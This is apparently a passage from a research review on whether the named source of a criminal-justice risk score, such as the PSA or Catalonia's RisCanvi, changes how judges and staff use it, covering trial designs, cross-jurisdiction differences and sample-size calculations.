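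*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports a trial that randomly assigned cases to come with or without the PSA, the strongest design so far for measuring how the presence of a risk score affects court decisions. The trial found no significant difference in judges' error rates between the two groups. Because judges received the name, scores and recommendation together, the trial cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation or of the source label.

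The null result is also not very precise. If the trial divided its 1,891 cases evenly and judges imposed a strict condition in a quarter of them, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The trial would probably detect an effect as large as Kentucky's 6 points, but could easily miss one of 2 or 3 points. A label effect would probably be even smaller. An average near zero can also result from shorter sentences for some people and longer ones for others, as Virginia's results illustrate.

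A trial that shows a judge scores in only some cases can change how she decides the others. Suppose a judge who has never seen the PSA would release 60 percent of defendants, and one who always sees it would release 70 percent. A judge in a trial who sees it in half her cases may learn that a pending charge adds a lot of points, and begin to give it similar weight when there is no score. If she then releases 66 percent of defendants without scores and 70 percent of those with them, the trial will show an effect of 4 percentage points instead of 10. Randomizing the cases doesn't solve this, because the same judge decides the cases in both groups.

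How often judges receive the score may also affect how they use it. A judge who receives one in every twentieth case might give it unusual attention because it is rare, or skip it because she has no routine for using it. If she receives one in every case, she might come to rely on it or stop reading it. A trial that supplies the score in half the cases measures responsiveness at that frequency, but a court may eventually adopt a different one. Judges may also follow a recommendation more carefully, or explain an override more fully, when they know researchers will study their decisions.

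Researchers could avoid the spillover by assigning each judge to receive the score in every case or in none, but they would learn less from the same number of cases. Suppose 20 judges decide 100 cases each, and 5 percent of the variation in decisions comes from differences between judges. The 2,000 cases then provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. Judges differ a great deal in how they use risk tools, so the results of a trial with few judges might mainly reflect which judges happened to be in each group.

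Researchers testing source labels would also have to choose whether to show each judge several labels or only one. A judge who saw several might notice that identical forms carried different names and guess the purpose of the study. Showing each judge only one label would require many judges.

A trial that varied the named source of a score needn't deceive anyone, because a score often has several true sources. The heading of the court report could read "Calculated by the Public Safety Assessment" in half the cases and "Prepared by Pretrial Services" in the other half. Every report could explain in full further down how the officer and the software produced the score, and the scores, the recommendation and the statement about who decides would be the same under either heading. If judges detain about a quarter of defendants, the trial would need roughly 6,500 cases to have an 80 percent chance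 of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in the detention rate, before allowing for differences between judges. The contrast between the labels would also be weaker than in the survey experiments, because no court could truthfully credit the score to another judge with ten years of experience.

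## Whether the effects carry over to other jurisdictions and tools

Nobody seems to have shown the same labelled score to comparable people in two jurisdictions, so it is unknown whether a label effect found in one place holds in another. The American and Japanese label experiments also differ in task, participants and crime. Other research can't answer the question either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the high-quality studies of how judges respond to risk tools cover only a few tools in a small set of mostly American settings.

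There are still good reasons to expect label effects to vary. Courts, parole boards and prisons differ in ways that could matter, and two experiments, neither of which varied the label, found that the use of a score can depend heavily on who reads it and whom it describes.

### A court, a parole board and a prison system

| | Sentencing court in Wisconsin | Parole Board for England and Wales | Prisons in Catalonia |
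|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One elected judge | A panel of an independent board | Staff assess risk, and a judge considers their evaluation in parole cases |
| What the decision is about | Punishment, deterrence and risk | Risk to the public | Parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation |
| Legal duty | Judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence | Panel must give written reasons | Staff must assess risk before release |

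The Wisconsin column is based on the state Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis*. A panel of the Parole Board for England and Wales decides whether a prisoner can be released without endangering the public. Punishment is not part of its test, so a change in its estimate of risk should affect its decision more directly than it would affect a court's sentence.

Conditions can also change within one jurisdiction. The Parole Board (Amendment) Rules 2022 barred prison and probation staff from giving a view on release in their reports to the Board. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in March 2023. A label effect measured on reports with a recommendation might not have held for reports written during the ban, even though the Board and the risk tools were the same.

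Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that the tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner to assign a low, medium or high risk level. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use that level in their own evaluations, which judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole. The named source of the risk level could therefore influence staff when they read the tool's output and judges when they read the staff's report.

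### What could change a label effect

The same job description can refer to different offices in different jurisdictions. "A judge with more than 10 years of experience" is an elected official in Wisconsin and a career judge in Spain, so people in the two places may have different reasons to trust such a judge.

The word "algorithm" is just as imprecise. Singh and Castillo describe RisCanvi as a logistic regression, but Castillo and co-authors had earlier written that a group of experts chose its weights, which are whole numbers from −3 to 3. If the earlier account is right, a court could truthfully attribute a RisCanvi score to either an algorithm or a group of experts.

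Tools also differ in how much trust they deserve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine tools used at sentencing, in which the studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 (barely better than guessing) to 0.75. A reader who knows the tools' records should give more weight to one at the top of that range, so the effect of naming one tool is weak evidence of the effect of naming another.

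A legal duty to give reasons could reduce the effect of naming a score's source in two ways. Wisconsin judges must give reasons that would support the sentence without the score, so the score's source could have less influence. Where judges must explain only their overrides, as in Kentucky, some may follow a recommendation to avoid having to explain themselves, whoever produced it. No experiment has tested either possibility.

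The form of the score matters because a small change in the weight a reader gives the score can alter an answer expressed as a percentage but leave an answer of low, medium or high unchanged, unless the reader was already close to a cut-off.

The cut-offs are partly a matter of policy. An audit in the Catalan Justice Department's repository, *auditoria algorisme riscanvi informe final*, concluded that no cut-offs for RisCanvi perform well on every measure of accuracy. It recommended that experts review the current cut-offs in light of how staff use the tool. Someone who disregards a "high" rating may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the cut-off.

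Two scores that look alike can predict different outcomes. The Departament de Justícia's *Manual d'aplicació del protocol de valoració RisCanvi* (2019) covers five risks, including self-harm, violence in prison and breaking the conditions of a sentence. Singh and Castillo explain that, for reoffending, RisCanvi predicts whether a released person will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. By that measure, 39 percent of people released between 2010 and 2019 reoffended. The PSA's new-arrest score predicts whether a person will be arrested again before trial. A 30 percent risk of returning to prison is not equivalent to a 30 percent risk of arrest before trial, and a reader who confuses the two may seem to distrust the source.

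Experience with a tool could strengthen or weaken a label effect, depending on what people have seen it get right and wrong. Catalan staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months, so many of them are familiar with RisCanvi. However, Euronews (2024) reports that an outside audit found frontline staff confused about how the tool arrives at a risk level. The head of the auditing firm, Eticas, said there were no data on how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

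### The same task for online participants and professionals

Between December 2020 and July 2021, researchers asked 609 people to forecast reoffending from the 23 facts that RisCanvi uses to predict violent crime after release. They recruited 541 of these people, all residents of Catalonia, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The other 68 were "targeted" participants with relevant training: 25 data science students and practitioners, 4 criminology students and 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan Justice Department.

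Each participant judged eleven cases, which the researchers had created by mixing the details of similar real prisoners. Participants made a first forecast, and everyone outside the control groups then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. The algorithm was a logistic regression built for the study, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for RisCanvi. Its AUC on the original eleven cases was only 0.61, so the researchers replaced two of them after the first online round, which raised it to 0.75. The 247 people in that round therefore judged a slightly different set of cases from later participants.

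After seeing the prediction, participants with a background in criminology or the prison system revised 37 percent of their forecasts, compared with 26 percent for online participants and 13 percent for data scientists. Professional experience evidently doesn't always make people ignore an algorithm, although it seemed to among the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues studied.

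The comparison is rough, though. The targeted participants' first forecasts were generally further from the algorithm's, so they had more to revise, and the share of forecasts revised doesn't measure how much people changed them. The groups were also small. If people's revision rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 37 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points with 29 participants, so the true rate might not differ from the online participants' rate.

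Accuracy improved in most groups. The targeted participants' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. In the second of three rounds with online participants, average AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 when participants saw the prediction as a probability, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 when they saw it as a rank relative to other prisoners. The difference between formats was not statistically significant, so the study does not show whether the format matters.

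The control group in that round, which never saw a prediction, had an AUC of 0.65, higher than that of the first forecasts by people who were about to see one. The control group had only 17 members, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who expected help put less effort into their first answers. If so, experiments that ask for a first estimate may overstate the weight of advice, because people who know that advice is coming are less committed to their own estimate. The bias could also vary between jurisdictions if people in some are more used to having a tool.

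### What the Catalan professionals said

Thirteen of the targeted participants later joined focus groups, including six Justice Department professionals, most of them psychologists. Some of the professionals believed they had been using the real RisCanvi, although the introduction had clearly stated that this was a different algorithm. Experienced readers may therefore respond more to the source they have in mind than to the one the experiment names, so an experiment that uses an invented algorithm could measure their opinion of one they already know.

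The professionals also described adjusting their answers on some risk factors to "compensate" for others, so that the final score matched what they thought appropriate. A score produced this way is partly the assessor's own judgment. The label "algorithm" would be less accurate for it than for a PSA score, because the PSA uses matters of record that leave much less to interpretation.

The psychologists worried that judges might discard their professional reports in favor of the tool's result, but nobody has tested whether Catalan judges give the algorithm more weight than the psychologist.

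The professionals considered a risk above 30 percent high, while some data scientists didn't consider even 50 percent high. So two people could give a score the same weight and reach the same estimate, but still recommend different decisions.

The experiment compared how groups of readers used a prediction from one kind of source. It shows that the use of a score can vary with the reader's background, but it doesn't measure how the named source affects any group's use of the score.

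### Richer and poorer defendants

A score's effect can depend as much on the person it describes as on the person reading it. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a defendant convicted of a drug offense. The researchers randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information. The poorer defendant was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and the more affluent one was a computer technician with a degree.

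The table shows the probability of being sentenced to jail or prison. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a digest that quotes the article.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% | 15.4 points higher |
| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% | 15.1 points lower |

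Including the risk information reversed which defendant judges were more likely to incarcerate, but its average effect across the two defendants was almost exactly zero.

Skeem and colleagues think judges saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime until the risk information prompted them to think about the future and see poverty as a reason to expect more crime. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not measure judges' beliefs about blame or risk. The evidence for the reversal is fairly strong. With about 85 judges per version, each 15-point change is only about as large as its margin of error, but the 30-point difference between the two changes is well outside its margin of about 21 points.

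This result suggests that the effect of risk information on a county's incarceration rate depends on how many of its defendants are poor. Suppose two counties have the same judges and the same tool, but 80 percent of defendants are poor in one and 20 percent in the other. If the experimental effects held exactly, risk information would raise the incarceration rate by about 9 percentage points in the first county and lower it by about 9 in the second. Real effects would probably be smaller. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and they warn that the result may not hold for other crimes, lower-risk defendants or more detailed case files.

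This presence effect depends on the defendant, and a label effect could too, though the experiment didn't test different sources. If judges trusted an algorithm more than a probation officer when the defendant was poor but less when the defendant was rich, the results of an experiment that described only one kind of defendant would be misleading for a court that sees both.

### A field experiment on college admissions

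Testing these effects in a working agency raises an ethical problem, because researchers can't knowingly give someone a worse score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective US university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well from the same kinds of information. One was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10.

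The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applications (73 percent), and the average gap among these was about two points. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each application, without telling them which model had produced it. Officers therefore saw the higher score for some applicants and the lower score for others, but neither model was known to be inferior.

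Showing the more favorable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = .21). The effect didn't grow consistently with the gap between the scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model barely affected decisions.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 percentage points lower to 1.1 points higher. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an increase of 1.1 points would have made an applicant more than a quarter more likely to be admitted. Although the data rule out officers following the score mechanically, the effect could still be large enough to matter to an applicant.

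Lee and colleagues also note that the officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but ignored modest differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at it, because the models predicted whom the university would admit.

The experiment varied the value of the score but kept its source label the same, so it did not measure a label effect or a presence effect. A justice agency could adapt it to measure a label effect by randomizing both which of two equally defensible scores appears and which of two truthful source labels appears above it. If a more favorable score raised the release rate by 4 percentage points under one label and by 1 point under the other, readers would be giving the score more weight under the first label. This design doesn't require anyone to write down a first estimate, which would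 be odd to ask of a judge in a live case.

The experiment needs many cases. If the two models disagreed about 14,305 people and the agency released about half of them, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 4.7 points between the two labels. Singh and Castillo's ten years of data on Catalan releases contain only 17,542 cases, and the models would agree on some of those.

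Singh and Castillo also found that many similarly accurate models can exist for RisCanvi's task, and they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A prisoner given the higher of two defensible scores could reasonably object that an equally good model rated him safer, and his liberty may depend on the score. Their policy would rule out the half of the design that randomizes the score, but an agency that adopted it could still randomize the label.

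### How many people a comparison needs

Survey experiments are easier to run in several countries, but they also need more people than most researchers recruit. For two labels, the number of independent people needed per label is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the weight of advice has a standard deviation of 0.35 and the labels differ by 0.05, then

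*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 0.1225 / 0.0025 ≈ 769

This sample size is enough to detect a label effect in one jurisdiction. Testing whether the effect differs in a second jurisdiction takes more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. The test has four groups, one for each label in each jurisdiction, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two label effects, such as 0.06 in one jurisdiction and 0.01 in the other, takes about 1,537 people in each group, or 6,148 in total.

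Having each person judge several cases reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of cases. If the weights that one person gives in different cases have a correlation of 0.3, eight forecasts from that person provide about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. The comparison between jurisdictions would then need about 600 people in each group, or 2,400 in total. Recruiting that many lay people online is feasible, but recruiting that many judges is not. A study with 340 judges, as many as Skeem and colleagues recruited, could still detect a difference of about 0.07 between two labels within one country if each judged eight cases.

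Smaller studies can easily make countries appear to differ when they don't. Suppose the true label effect is 0.05 everywhere, and researchers in two countries each test it with 100 people per label and one forecast per person. Each team has about a 17 percent chance of finding a significant effect. The chance is about 3 percent that both teams will find one, 69 percent that neither will, and 28 percent that only one will. A reader could mistake that last result for a cultural difference.

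Larger samples fix that problem, but they don't make up for studying too few jurisdictions. Suppose label effects vary between jurisdictions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and researchers measure the effect perfectly in three of them. The estimated average across all jurisdictions would still have a margin of error of about 0.12, twice the 0.06 difference between the algorithm and the judge in the American forecasting experiments. With ten jurisdictions, the margin would fall to about 0.04. Researchers would therefore learn more about whether a label effect generalizes by running the same modest experiment in ten court systems than by running a huge one in two.
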